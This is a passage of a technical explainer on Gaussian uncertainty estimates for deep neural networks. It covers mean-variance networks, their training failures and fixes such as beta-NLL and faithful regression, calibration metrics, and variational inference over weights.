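# Gaussian uncertainty estimates for deep neural networks, and their limits

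## What does it mean to put a Gaussian on a network's weights or on its predictions?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of sensor readings, into an output. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable factors called weights, adds the products and applies a fixed curved function to the sum. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and training is the search for good values for them. A computer runs the network on examples with known answers, calculates a loss (a single number that grows as the outputs move away from those answers) and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this thousands of times. When the answer is a number, the usual loss is the average squared error.

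Training a neural network produces one set of weights, which gives one answer for each new input. That answer may be accurate to three decimal places or close to a guess, and the output looks the same either way. Uncertainty quantification methods add an estimate of the likely error, most commonly as a Gaussian.

The Gaussian, or normal distribution, is a symmetrical bell curve. Two numbers define it completely: the mean μ, where the peak sits, and the variance σ², which sets the width. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation σ, which has the same units as the quantity being described. A quantity that follows the Gaussian N(μ, σ²) lies within one standard deviation of the mean 68.3% of the time and within two 95.4% of the time. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and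 Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts the remaining life of a bearing as 120 ± 15 weeks. If that is a 95% range, the mean is 120 weeks and the standard deviation is about 7.7 weeks.

### Two places for the bell curve

*Interval Neural Networks* (Oala, Heiss and colleagues, 2020) describes popular uncertainty methods as putting a density, usually Gaussian, on either a network's parameters or its predictions. The paper's own method uses lower and upper bounds instead.

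With a Gaussian on the prediction, the weights remain fixed numbers, but the network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each input x. The variance describes aleatoric uncertainty, which is how much the true value would scatter if the same input came up repeatedly. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. The readings differ a little each time, and taking more of them does not make any single reading less noisy. This noise often varies with the input. A laser range-finder, for example, makes larger errors on distant objects, so one fixed variance would be too large for near objects and too small for far ones. This line of work goes back to Nix and Weigend's *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), which added an output unit for the variance to an ordinary network.

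A Gaussian on the weights gives each weight a mean and a variance instead of a single value. The variance describes uncertainty about which network is right, which a limited set of examples can't eliminate. For example, the same network trained twice from different random starts ends up with different weights, though both versions may fit the data about equally well. Their predictions are mostly similar where training examples are dense and differ more where examples are sparse. This uncertainty, which more data would reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, made the approach practical, with error bars on both the weights and the output.

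Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with a weather forecaster. She may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% from very little data. Her uncertainty is mostly aleatoric in the first case and has a large epistemic part in the second. A Gaussian on the prediction alone cannot express epistemic uncertainty. For an input unlike anything in the training data, σ²(x) is itself extrapolated, and Valdenegro-Toro warns against expecting a learned noise level to be accurate there.

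### Bayes' rule and the predictive distribution

Let D stand for the training data and w for the complete list of weights. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution over weights once the data are in, called the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior p(w) describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data, typically small values around zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed answers if w were the right weights, so it is high for a network that fits well. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one.

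A prediction for a new input x averages over all possible networks, each counted according to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the predictive distribution. The first factor in the integral is the Gaussian on the prediction, and the second is the posterior, which a Gaussian on the weights approximates.

For a model that is a plain weighted sum, everything works out on paper. Nemani and colleagues take y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². If the posterior over the two weights is Gaussian, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, the predictive distribution is Gaussian too, and its variance is

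s₁²x₁² + s₂²x₂² + 2ρs₁s₂x₁x₂ + σ²

The last term is noise. The other terms come from uncertainty about the weights and depend on the input. With s₁ = 0.1, s₂ = 0.2, ρ = 0 and σ² = 1, weight uncertainty adds 0.05 to the variance at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and 5 at x₁ = x₂ = 10, while noise adds 1 at both inputs.

No such calculation is possible for a deep network. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the posterior intractable for all but the simplest networks. The evidence is an integral over every weight, and because the weights act through many layers of nonlinear functions, no formula solves it. Brute force also fails, because trying just two values for each of a million weights would mean checking a number of networks that has about 300,000 digits. The predictive integral runs over the same space, so it would be unsolvable even if the posterior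 were known.

Practitioners therefore make two approximations. First, they replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian, which they either find during training (by variational inference) or fit around the trained weights (the Laplace approximation). Second, they draw a few sets of weights from this distribution, run the network once with each, and average the resulting predictive distributions.

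### Adding the two variances

Suppose the sampled networks are mean-variance networks, so that each gives a mean and a variance of its own. The law of total variance combines them:

total variance = average of the variances + variance of the means

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second, which measures how much the networks' means differ, is the epistemic part. For example, suppose three sampled networks predict N(9, 1), N(10, 1) and N(11, 4) for the same input. The average of their means is 10, and their average variance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The means lie 1, 0 and 1 away from 10, so the variance of the means is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The total variance is 2.67, so the standard deviation is 1.63 and the approximate 95% range is 10 ± 3.2.

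It is approximate because the mixture of the three Gaussians is not itself Gaussian. The mixture puts 94.4% of its probability between 6.8 and 13.2, which is close enough to 95%. The remaining 5.6% is split unevenly, with 4.5% above the range and 1.1% below it, because the widest of the three curves is also the furthest to the right. The single Gaussian loses this imbalance because it is symmetric.

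Nemani and colleagues point out that more training data or a better model can narrow the range when epistemic uncertainty dominates, but that users have to plan around it when aleatoric uncertainty dominates. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* (Heskes, 1996) makes a related distinction in the language of classical statistics. A confidence interval concerns the gap between the network's output and the true underlying curve, while a prediction interval concerns the gap between the output and the observed value. The second gap also includes the noise, so the prediction interval always encloses the confidence interval.

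### The split depends on the model

Gillis and Trappenberg call the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts a modelling convention, and an example from Nemani and colleagues supports this. The true function in the example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, but the first model receives only x₁. With x₁ alone, the scatter caused by x₂ is indistinguishable from noise, and more examples of the same kind would not remove it. Nemani and colleagues class this scatter as epistemic because adding x₂ as an input removes much of it, but calling it aleatoric is also defensible. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes a recent defence of the two terms, in which "reducible" has a meaning only once someone has stated what may change, whether that is the amount of data, the inputs or the type of model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise treats aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible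 within a chosen framework, since a richer model can find structure in what appeared to be noise.

The computed terms can also fail to measure what they are meant to. Nix and Weigend tried their method on measurements of a laser's intensity in which the only real noise was rounding error, at most 0.5 either way, but the predicted standard deviations ran up to 6.92. As they recognised, the variance of the Gaussian on the prediction included the network's misfit as well as the noise.

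The epistemic term has the opposite failing, because it measures only disagreement. If all three networks in the example above made the same mistake, their means would coincide and the term would be zero. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), a position paper, lists shared bias, the limits of the model type and changes in the data as further components of epistemic uncertainty. Another position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), cites experiments in which aleatoric estimates were about as good at spotting unfamiliar inputs as epistemic estimates, which are supposed to serve that purpose. It concludes that no exact split between the two is possible. The total is probably safer to rely on than either term.

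### Four yardsticks

Researchers cannot observe the correct uncertainty for a prediction, so they judge the Gaussian's width by comparing it with the network's errors on data not used in training.

The negative log-likelihood is low when the predicted distribution gives high density to the value that actually occurred. For a Gaussian it is

½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalizes width, and the second penalizes errors that are large for the stated width. Suppose the true value lies 2 units from the mean. A variance of 4 gives a score of 2.11, a variance of 100 gives 3.24 and a variance of 0.25 gives 8.23, so the score penalizes false confidence far more than excess caution here. Statisticians call the score proper because only the true distribution achieves the best value on average. But the score combines errors in the mean and the width, so a poor score may come from either.

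A network is calibrated when its stated confidence matches observed frequency, so about 90% of its 90% ranges should contain the true value, and likewise at every other level. Coverage is the share of ranges at one level that contain the true value. Coverage below the stated level means the network is overconfident, and coverage above it means the ranges are wider than necessary. Coverage is usually averaged over all inputs, which is called marginal coverage. This average can mislead, because a method that gives every prediction the same range may reach exactly 95% coverage without showing which predictions are risky.

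The last measure, the correlation between uncertainty and error, addresses that weakness. It is high when the predictions with wide ranges are also the ones with large errors, and a user needs this to treat the width as a stand-in for the error. Oala and colleagues stress that a confident prediction may still be wrong. However, correlation doesn't measure scale, because halving every standard deviation leaves it unchanged but lowers the coverage of a well-calibrated two-deviation range from 95.4% to 68.3%.

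Nix and Weigend already reported coverage and correlation side by side, for artificial data with truly Gaussian noise and for the laser:

| On new data | Artificial data | Laser data | Exact Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors within one standard deviation | 67.0% | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Errors within two standard deviations | 94.6% | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Correlation of predicted width with error | 0.548 | 0.366 | |

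The correlation of 0.548 is close to the 0.584 between the errors and the true noise level, which Nix and Weigend knew at every point in the artificial data. Even the true noise level correlates only moderately with the errors, because a draw from a wide distribution often lands near the middle. The laser result is more worrying, since its two-deviation coverage had been 94.9% on the training data.

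### Classification

When the answer is a category, the network already outputs a distribution, one probability per class, so there is less need for a Gaussian on the prediction. A Gaussian on the weights is used as before, by sampling several networks and averaging their probabilities. *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (MacKay, 1992) found that this averaging makes the outputs less extreme than those of the single most probable network and improves performance.

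For classification, entropy replaces variance. It measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual networks is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the first class 90% while another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the epistemic part, which reflects their disagreement, is 0.53 bits. With two classes the total can't exceed 1 bit, so the epistemic part must be small when the aleatoric part is large. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) finds that some combinations of the two parts are impossible for a given number of classes and sampled networks.

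### Why a Gaussian

Much of the Gaussian's appeal is convenience. Its likelihood and entropy have short closed-form expressions, and if the variance is constant, the negative log-likelihood reduces to squared error. It takes two numbers per prediction, or two per weight if the weights are independent. It is also easy to sample from, by drawing z from a standard Gaussian and computing μ + σz. Nix and Weigend also argued that estimating the width of an assumed shape takes far fewer examples than estimating the full shape of a distribution.

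The principled reason for using a Gaussian is that it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and variance, so it assumes the least beyond those two numbers. It is a sensible choice when you know nothing else about the errors, but this is not evidence that real errors are Gaussian. Nix and Weigend knew that the errors in their laser data were not, and they noted that their method could instead use any single-peaked distribution with a few parameters.

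## How does a network learn to predict its own variance, and where does the training fail?

The training data for a mean-variance network contain an observed value for each input but no variance. An age-estimation dataset, for example, pairs each photograph with the person's age but doesn't record how hard that age is to guess. The network has to infer the variance from the size of its own errors. Much of the difficulty in training arises because those errors keep changing while the network is also learning to predict the mean.

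### Two outputs and one loss

Nix and Weigend's original design has two sub-networks that share only the inputs. One outputs the mean μ(x) and the other the variance σ²(x). Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, note that modern versions typically add a second output unit to one network, so both outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Sharing may help. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025), which predicts how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a receiver, compared shared, partly shared and independent networks. Their negative log-likelihoods on validation data (lower is better) were 3.37, 3.41 and 3.46, and the independent networks varied about ten times as much between runs as the shared ones.

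An output unit can produce any number, but a variance must be positive. The network therefore passes its raw variance output s through a function such as softplus, ln(1 + eˢ), which turns −5 into 0.007, 0 into 0.69 and 5 into 5.007. The exponential function also works.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood, the same score that serves as a yardstick for finished networks. It starts from the probability density of the observed value y:

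p(y | x) = (1 / √(2πσ²)) exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

Training looks for the weights that make all the observed values together as probable as possible, which means maximising the product of these densities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Without the constant ½ ln 2π, each training example contributes

L = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

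The gradients give the rate at which this loss changes with each output:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

The training data contain no variances, so the network learns them from its own squared errors. The gradient of the loss with respect to the variance is positive when the predicted variance exceeds the squared error and negative when it is smaller, so gradient descent moves the variance towards the squared error. If many similar inputs share one predicted variance, it settles at their average squared error. For example, errors of −2, −1, 1 and 2 give a variance of 2.5.

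### Well-fitted points pull harder

The gradient for the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance. Suppose that two training points have errors of 1 and 0.1, and that the predicted variances match the squared errors, at 1 and 0.01. The gradients are then 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10. With squared error as the loss, they would be 1 and 0.1. The point that already fits well now has ten times the influence of the other instead of a tenth.

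This weighting helps if the variance reflects real noise. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity with noise variances of 1 and 0.01. The plain average of their readings has a variance of 0.25, but weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance reduces this to 0.0099. Nix and Weigend reported that this weighted-regression effect improved their predictions on new data. Sluijterman and colleagues support the weighting with the Gauss–Markov theorem, which implies that inverse-variance weighting gives the most precise unbiased linear estimate for a linear model with known noise.

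But a large error may also mean that the network has not learned that region yet. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) describe a vicious circle in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. The predicted variance rises where the fit is poor, so the points there have less influence on the mean, and the fit stays poor.

Their main example is a sine wave, y = 0.4 sin(2πx), with very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. A network trained on the negative log-likelihood still fit poorly after 10 million, and changing the optimiser, the settings or the architecture did not fix this. This network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance large enough to account for the rest of the wave. Errors above and below the line balanced,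 so training did little to bend it. When the network began to fit the wave at one end, the variance there shrank and those points dominated the training.

A flat line through this wave has an average squared error of 0.08, while a perfect fit leaves the noise variance of 0.0001, so a well-fitted point gets about 800 times the weight of a badly fitted one. Seitzer and colleagues described this imbalance in terms of sampling probability. Under equal weighting, training would draw any given point with a probability of about one in 1,000, but in the poorly fitted region the effective probability fell to about one in 100,000.

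Sluijterman and colleagues add a second explanation, that the loss can have several local minima. In their example, 100 values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another 100 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The model fits a separate variance to each group but a single mean to both. It can place the mean near 2 and treat the second group as very noisy, or place it near 5 and treat the first group as very noisy. The solution near 5 has the lower loss, but training that starts near 2 can stay there.

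Seitzer and colleagues also found this failure outside toy problems, in networks trained to predict how an object slides when an agent acts on it. The likelihood-trained network assigned a high variance to part of the data and learned little from it. Those examples were the most important ones, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions.

### Reweighting the loss

The remedy from Seitzer and colleagues, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

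L_β = sg[σ²ᵝ] · (½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here sg means "stop gradient", so the computer treats the factor in brackets as a constant when it calculates gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y) / σ²⁻²ᵝ. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. For the two points with errors of 1 and 0.1, β = 0.5 makes both gradients equal to 1.

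Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. In the sliding-object task, it reduced the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as training on squared error (0.0068). On 12 small benchmark datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data, β-NLL recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With β = 0.5, its accuracy was statistically tied with the best method on seven datasets, compared with five for the ordinary likelihood and all 12 for squared error. β-NLL also adds a setting to tune, and its loss value no longer measures the quality of the model, so users have to track the ordinary negative log-likelihood separately.

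Another approach changes what the network outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) calls the joint training of mean and variance unstable and has its networks predict the Gaussian's natural parameters, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), from which simple algebra gives the mean and variance. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found, in a physics application, that the added stability can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise. Neither fix has become the standard. *CAAL* (2026), which deals with atmospheric data, still compares its own loss with β-NLL, with a natural-parameter method, and with the "faithful" method described below.

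### Warm-up and separate penalties

Sluijterman and colleagues argue that much of this trouble was avoidable, because Nix and Weigend had recommended a warm-up that holds the variance constant and trains only the mean. This gives all points equal weight while the network learns the basic shape. They repeated the sine experiment with ten full waves, and without a warm-up the network again failed to learn the mean, however long it trained. With a warm-up it learned the mean well, although the variance appeared to overfit slightly.

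Their own addition concerns regularisation, which usually means a penalty on large weights that keeps the learned function smooth. Common practice applies the same penalty to the mean and the variance. But the two functions may differ greatly in smoothness: if the noise is constant, the variance is a flat line however complicated the mean is. A stronger penalty on the variance fixed the sine example even without a warm-up. Results on two UCI datasets, about the drag on yacht hulls and the energy needs of buildings, illustrate both remedies:

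| Root-mean-square error | Yacht | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| No warm-up, same penalty | 8.87 | 2.20 |
| No warm-up, separate penalties | 3.31 | 0.468 |
| Warm-up, same penalty | 1.00 | 0.850 |
| Warm-up, separate penalties | 0.917 | 0.507 |

On other datasets, such as Boston house prices, neither remedy made a clear difference. The warm-up adds little work beyond an extra training stage. Separate penalties take more computation to tune. With four candidate strengths for each, there are 16 combinations, and ten-fold cross-validation turns these into 160 training runs. For users who can't run that many, Sluijterman and colleagues suggest a penalty on the variance ten times as strong as the one on the mean.

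The best way to train after the warm-up is less clear. Statistical theory favours training both outputs together, because the mean estimate can then account for where the noise is, but Sluijterman and colleagues found no consistent advantage over freezing the mean. In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) recommend alternating updates between the two outputs, because a variance estimate from a single observation makes sense only if the mean is known.

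### Protecting the mean completely

A stricter approach guarantees that adding a variance output can't harm the mean at all. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, call a network faithful if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network trained without the variance output. They achieve this with two changes to the training:

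- They multiply the gradient for the mean by the variance, which cancels the division and leaves the plain error, μ − y.
- They stop the variance gradient at the variance output's own layers, so it never alters the layers that both outputs share.

After these changes, the shared layers and the mean output receive the same updates as they would under squared error. A network trained this way therefore predicts the same mean at every step as one trained with squared error, provided both start from the same weights and see the examples in the same order.

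Both changes are necessary in practice. On a UCI dataset about ship engines, with outputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, ordinary likelihood training had an error of 0.533, against 0.0247 for the network without a variance output. Rescaling the gradient alone gave 0.207 and blocking it alone gave 0.581, while doing both matched the 0.0247 of the network without a variance output. β-NLL with β = 0.5 reached 0.159. Stirn and colleagues also tested a dataset with one isolated point at each end. Ordinary training never fitted one of these points and raised the variance there instead. Setting β = 0.5 did not fully fix this, but the faithful method and β = 1 fitted both points.

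A reliable mean also helps separate noise from misfit, which the predicted variance normally combines. Stirn and colleagues had repeated measurements of how well CRISPR-Cas13, a gene-silencing system, worked on different RNA sequences. They trained one network on the individual measurements and another on their averages, in which much of the noise cancels. Subtracting the second network's variance from the first's gives an estimate of the measurement noise. The same subtraction recovered artificial noise they had added to images of handwritten digits. The method requires both noisy and cleaner versions of the data, which most projects don't have.

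The guarantee also prevents the variance output from improving the mean. In some of the CRISPR experiments, β-NLL was more accurate, with an error of 0.272 against 0.279 in one case.

### Features that serve only the mean

Blocking the variance gradient has another drawback. A network's hidden layers turn the input into features, intermediate quantities that the output units combine. In a faithful network, only the gradient from the mean shapes the shared features. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, in which the mean depends only on x₁ and the noise level only on x₂. Nothing in training for the mean makes the hidden layers retain x₂, and once they discard it, no variance output can recover it.

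Jordahn and colleagues saw signs of this on QM9, a dataset of small molecules and their chemical properties. When they set aside the molecules with the largest predicted variances, the faithful network's average error on the rest rose, when it should have fallen. They suspect the missing features are the cause but treat this as a hypothesis.

Classification is less prone to this problem. A smooth classifier's predicted probability has to pass through 50% between one class and the other, so the prediction automatically includes some uncertainty near the boundary. In regression with a separate variance output, a smooth mean doesn't limit how small the predicted variance can be.

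### When the network fits every training point

Large networks can pass through every training point exactly, noise included. As the training errors approach zero, the loss reduces to ½ ln σ², which has no minimum. Its gradient with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²), which is always positive, so training keeps reducing the variance. It does so faster as the variance shrinks, because the gradient rises from 0.5 at a variance of 1 to 50 at a variance of 0.01. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, point out that one perfectly fitted point is enough to make the loss unstable if nothing else restrains the variance.

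This variance collapse can produce a very large loss on new data. If the predicted variance is one millionth and the new error is 0.1, the negative log-likelihood is about 4,993. Jordahn and colleagues found the effect in most of the networks they trained on QM9. For one property, the energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital, ordinary likelihood training gave an average negative log-likelihood of 281 on test molecules.

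Jordahn and colleagues brought that figure down to −1.94 by multiplying every predicted variance by the same constant c, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best c as the average of (y − μ)²/σ² over those data. If that average is 400, for instance, every predicted standard deviation grows by a factor of 20. One constant is often enough because the collapsed variances tend to stay in the right order, with larger values for harder molecules, even though their scale is badly wrong. The correction made much less difference on two tabular datasets, probably because training stopped before the networks had fitted every point.

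Regularisation is the other defence, but Wong-Toi and colleagues found that even a tiny penalty on the mean can produce the opposite failure, in which the mean stays flat and the variance output accounts for all the variation as noise. They trained many networks with different penalties and plotted the results as a phase diagram, which had sharp boundaries between overfitting and underfitting and a region of good fits in between. To test whether the architecture was responsible, they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions, solved for the best ones numerically, and got much the same diagram.

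The map also suggests a faster way to tune the two settings, one of which controls the total penalty relative to the data and the other the mean's share of that penalty. Wong-Toi and colleagues search only along a diagonal on which the two rise together, so trying 20 values of each takes 20 trained networks instead of 400. On the UCI concrete-strength dataset, this search gave a mean squared error of 0.11, while β-NLL averaged 14.99 over six runs with a standard deviation of 28.75, so some of its runs must have failed badly.

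Twenty full training runs are still too many for a very large model. Jordahn and colleagues also object that large networks often keep improving on new data after fitting every training point. A penalty that prevents the exact fit may therefore correct the variance but reduce accuracy.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The loss is computed only on training examples, so it does not determine the variance elsewhere. Detlefsen and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 points between x = 0 and x = 10, drawn from a wave whose height and noise both grow with x. The predicted mean was almost perfect within that range. The predicted variance was too small there and did not rise outside it, where the predicted mean was wrong.

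They explain the low values inside the range by a shortage of local data. Few training points lie close to any given input, and an estimate from a few points is usually too low because 68% of squared errors are smaller than the true variance, while a few very large ones raise the average. Part of their remedy is to train on batches of neighbouring points, so that each update includes several errors from the same region. This requires computing the distances between all pairs of training points in advance, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the dataset's size.

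For inputs outside the range, they build the desired behaviour into the network:

σ²(x) = (1 − ν(d)) · σ²_net(x) + ν(d) · η

Here d is the distance from x to the nearest of a set of points that represent the training data, and ν rises from about 0 to 1 as d grows. The network's own variance therefore applies close to the data, and the variance approaches a fixed value η far away. The full method, which also includes a Student-t output, had the best likelihood on 10 of 13 UCI datasets. But the user chooses η, so the variance far from the data is assumed rather than learned. The method also requires a meaningful distance between inputs, which is hard to define for images.

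An ordinary variance output is sometimes larger for unfamiliar inputs. Jordahn and colleagues trained networks on QM9, then mixed in molecules from another dataset and measured how often an unfamiliar molecule received a larger variance than a familiar one, where 50% is chance. Over ten chemical properties, the average was about 82% for ordinary likelihood training and 67% for the faithful method. Results varied widely between properties, from 68% to 93% for ordinary training and as low as 40% for the faithful method, so a user would not know in advance how well the variance would separate unfamiliar molecules from familiar ones.

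### Adding the variance afterwards

Jordahn and colleagues propose leaving the variance out of the main training altogether. They first train a network on squared error in the usual way and freeze it. Then they run held-out examples through it and record the features zₗ at each layer l. For every layer they fit a small variance output, called a head:

σₗ²(x) = softplus(wₗ · zₗ(x))

The only new parameters are the weights wₗ, which are fitted by minimising the negative log-likelihood on the held-out data. The final prediction is an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians, one per layer. The Gaussians all have the same mean, so the variance of the mixture is the average of the heads' variances.

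Each step addresses one of the earlier problems. Fitting the variance cannot harm the mean, which is frozen. The network has never been fitted to the held-out examples, so its errors on them are realistic and the variance does not collapse. Earlier layers may still contain information that later ones have discarded or distorted. Nix and Weigend's original procedure also included a stage that fitted the variance on held-out data with the mean frozen.

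Results depend heavily on which layer the head uses. For the energy gap between two orbitals in QM9, heads on the first four feature layers each scored about −1.4, while the head on the last layer did much worse, averaging 38.2 and varying widely between runs. Further tests suggest that the last layer usually retains the information. When Jordahn and colleagues replaced the simple head with a small neural network, it fully closed the performance gap on ten of 13 prediction tasks. However, this network had about 100 times as many parameters as the layer-by-layer heads and failed badly when its penalty was poorly chosen.

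The table below shows some of their results, with the other methods rescaled on the same held-out data. U₀ is a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero. Lower values are better except for coverage, which should be 95%.

| Method | Average error, U₀ | Negative log-likelihood, U₀ | Negative log-likelihood, age from photographs | Negative log-likelihood, California house prices | Coverage of 95% ranges, 13 tasks |
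|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 5.64 | −2.85 | 3.43 | 0.663 | 90.6% |
| Ordinary likelihood | 5.89 | −2.93 | 3.37 | 0.546 | 95.8% |
| Natural parameters | 5.96 | −2.98 | 3.41 | 0.596 | 96.0% |
| β-NLL | 5.48 | −2.86 | 3.32 | 0.434 | 95.7% |
| Faithful | 5.62 | −2.32 | 3.60 | 0.494 | 89.5% |
| Heads added afterwards | 5.64 | −3.46 | 3.25 | 0.519 | 96.8% |

The added heads had the best likelihood on nine of the ten QM9 properties. For U₀, their average log-likelihood was 0.53 higher than that of ordinary training, so the predicted distribution gave the true value about 1.7 times the probability density, on a geometric average. β-NLL was still better on the house prices. The heads were also well behind on polarisability, the remaining QM9 property. There, the squared-error network they were attached to had a much larger average error than ordinary likelihood training (0.077 against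 0.044), and a variance head can account for errors in the mean but can't correct them.

The method's main attraction is that it works on models too large to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to UMA and AllScAIP, two chemistry foundation models (large networks that predict the energies of many kinds of molecules), each trained on 100 million molecules. With 10,000 held-out molecules, the heads improved the negative log-likelihood from 0.290 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.354 to −1.94 for AllScAIP. They compared the heads only with a constant variance, because training the rival methods from scratch was infeasible. The predicted variances also ranked the molecules well, since removing those with the largest predicted variances lowered the average error almost as fast as removing those with the largest actual errors.

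Once the features are stored, fitting the heads takes about an hour on an ordinary processor. On QM9, 200 held-out molecules were enough to beat the other methods for one of the energy properties. The main drawback is that the ranges tend to be slightly too wide. A single head that used all layers gave narrower ranges, but its 95% ranges contained only 93.2% of the true values, and on UMA its likelihood was worse than that of a constant variance.

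### Does the mean really suffer?

Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the failure that β-NLL and the faithful method were designed to fix. In their experiments, the older methods, including the ordinary likelihood, did well if training continued until the mean converged and was followed by rescaling on held-out data. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* likewise found that the ordinary likelihood beat squared error.

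Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers stopped training too soon. Researchers often decide when to stop by monitoring the negative log-likelihood on validation data. Variance collapse makes this value rise sharply, possibly long before the mean has finished improving. Keeping the network with the best validation score then leaves an undertrained mean, which looks like an optimisation failure. Jordahn and colleagues instead used the error of the mean to decide when to stop.

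This may explain some of the poor results in the literature, but it can't explain the failure on the sine wave. Seitzer and colleagues tracked the error of the mean itself through 10 million updates, and Sluijterman and colleagues found that longer training did not help. Network size more likely explains the difference. Jordahn and colleagues studied networks with enough capacity to fit every training point, and Seitzer and colleagues noticed that larger networks and larger training steps gave better results on the sine wave. A small network that has to fit an intricate, almost noiseless function is probably still at risk.

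Even in the newer experiments, ordinary likelihood training sometimes made the predicted mean less accurate. For U₀ and the three QM9 energy properties most closely related to it, average errors were 4% to 7% larger than with squared-error training. For polarisability and the California house prices, they were smaller. Any particular case can be checked directly against the kind of mean-only network that Stirn and colleagues use as a baseline, by removing the variance output, retraining on squared error and comparing the two networks' errors on held-out data.

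## How is a Gaussian over the weights learned during training?

A mean-variance network leaves out uncertainty about the weights. Variational inference includes it by searching a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the intractable posterior over the weights. This search is an optimisation problem, so ordinary training software can run it.

### Choosing the closest Gaussian

The usual family is the factorised Gaussian, q(w), in which each weight has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and is independent of the others. A network with a million weights then has two million numbers to learn, whereas a Gaussian with correlations between all the weights would need about 500 billion. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the independence assumption can make the predictive uncertainty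 too large as well as too small.

The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) ln [q(w) / p(w)] dw

The KL divergence is zero if q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p gives a different value. This order is the practical one because the average is over q, which is easy to sample from, rather than over the posterior.

The formula still appears to need the posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule for it gives

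KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[ln p(D | w)] + ln p(D)

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The last term is the logarithm of the evidence, the integral that no one can solve. But it is the same for every q, so the search can ignore it. The other two terms, with their signs reversed, form the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term measures how well networks drawn from q fit the data, and the second measures how far q is from the prior. The ELBO equals ln p(D) minus the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Since this divergence can't be negative, the ELBO never exceeds ln p(D), and raising it brings q closer to the posterior. However, ln p(D) is unknown, so we can tell during training that q is getting closer to the posterior, but not how close it is.

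### The penalty for one weight

If the prior for each weight is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the second term has a simple formula:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

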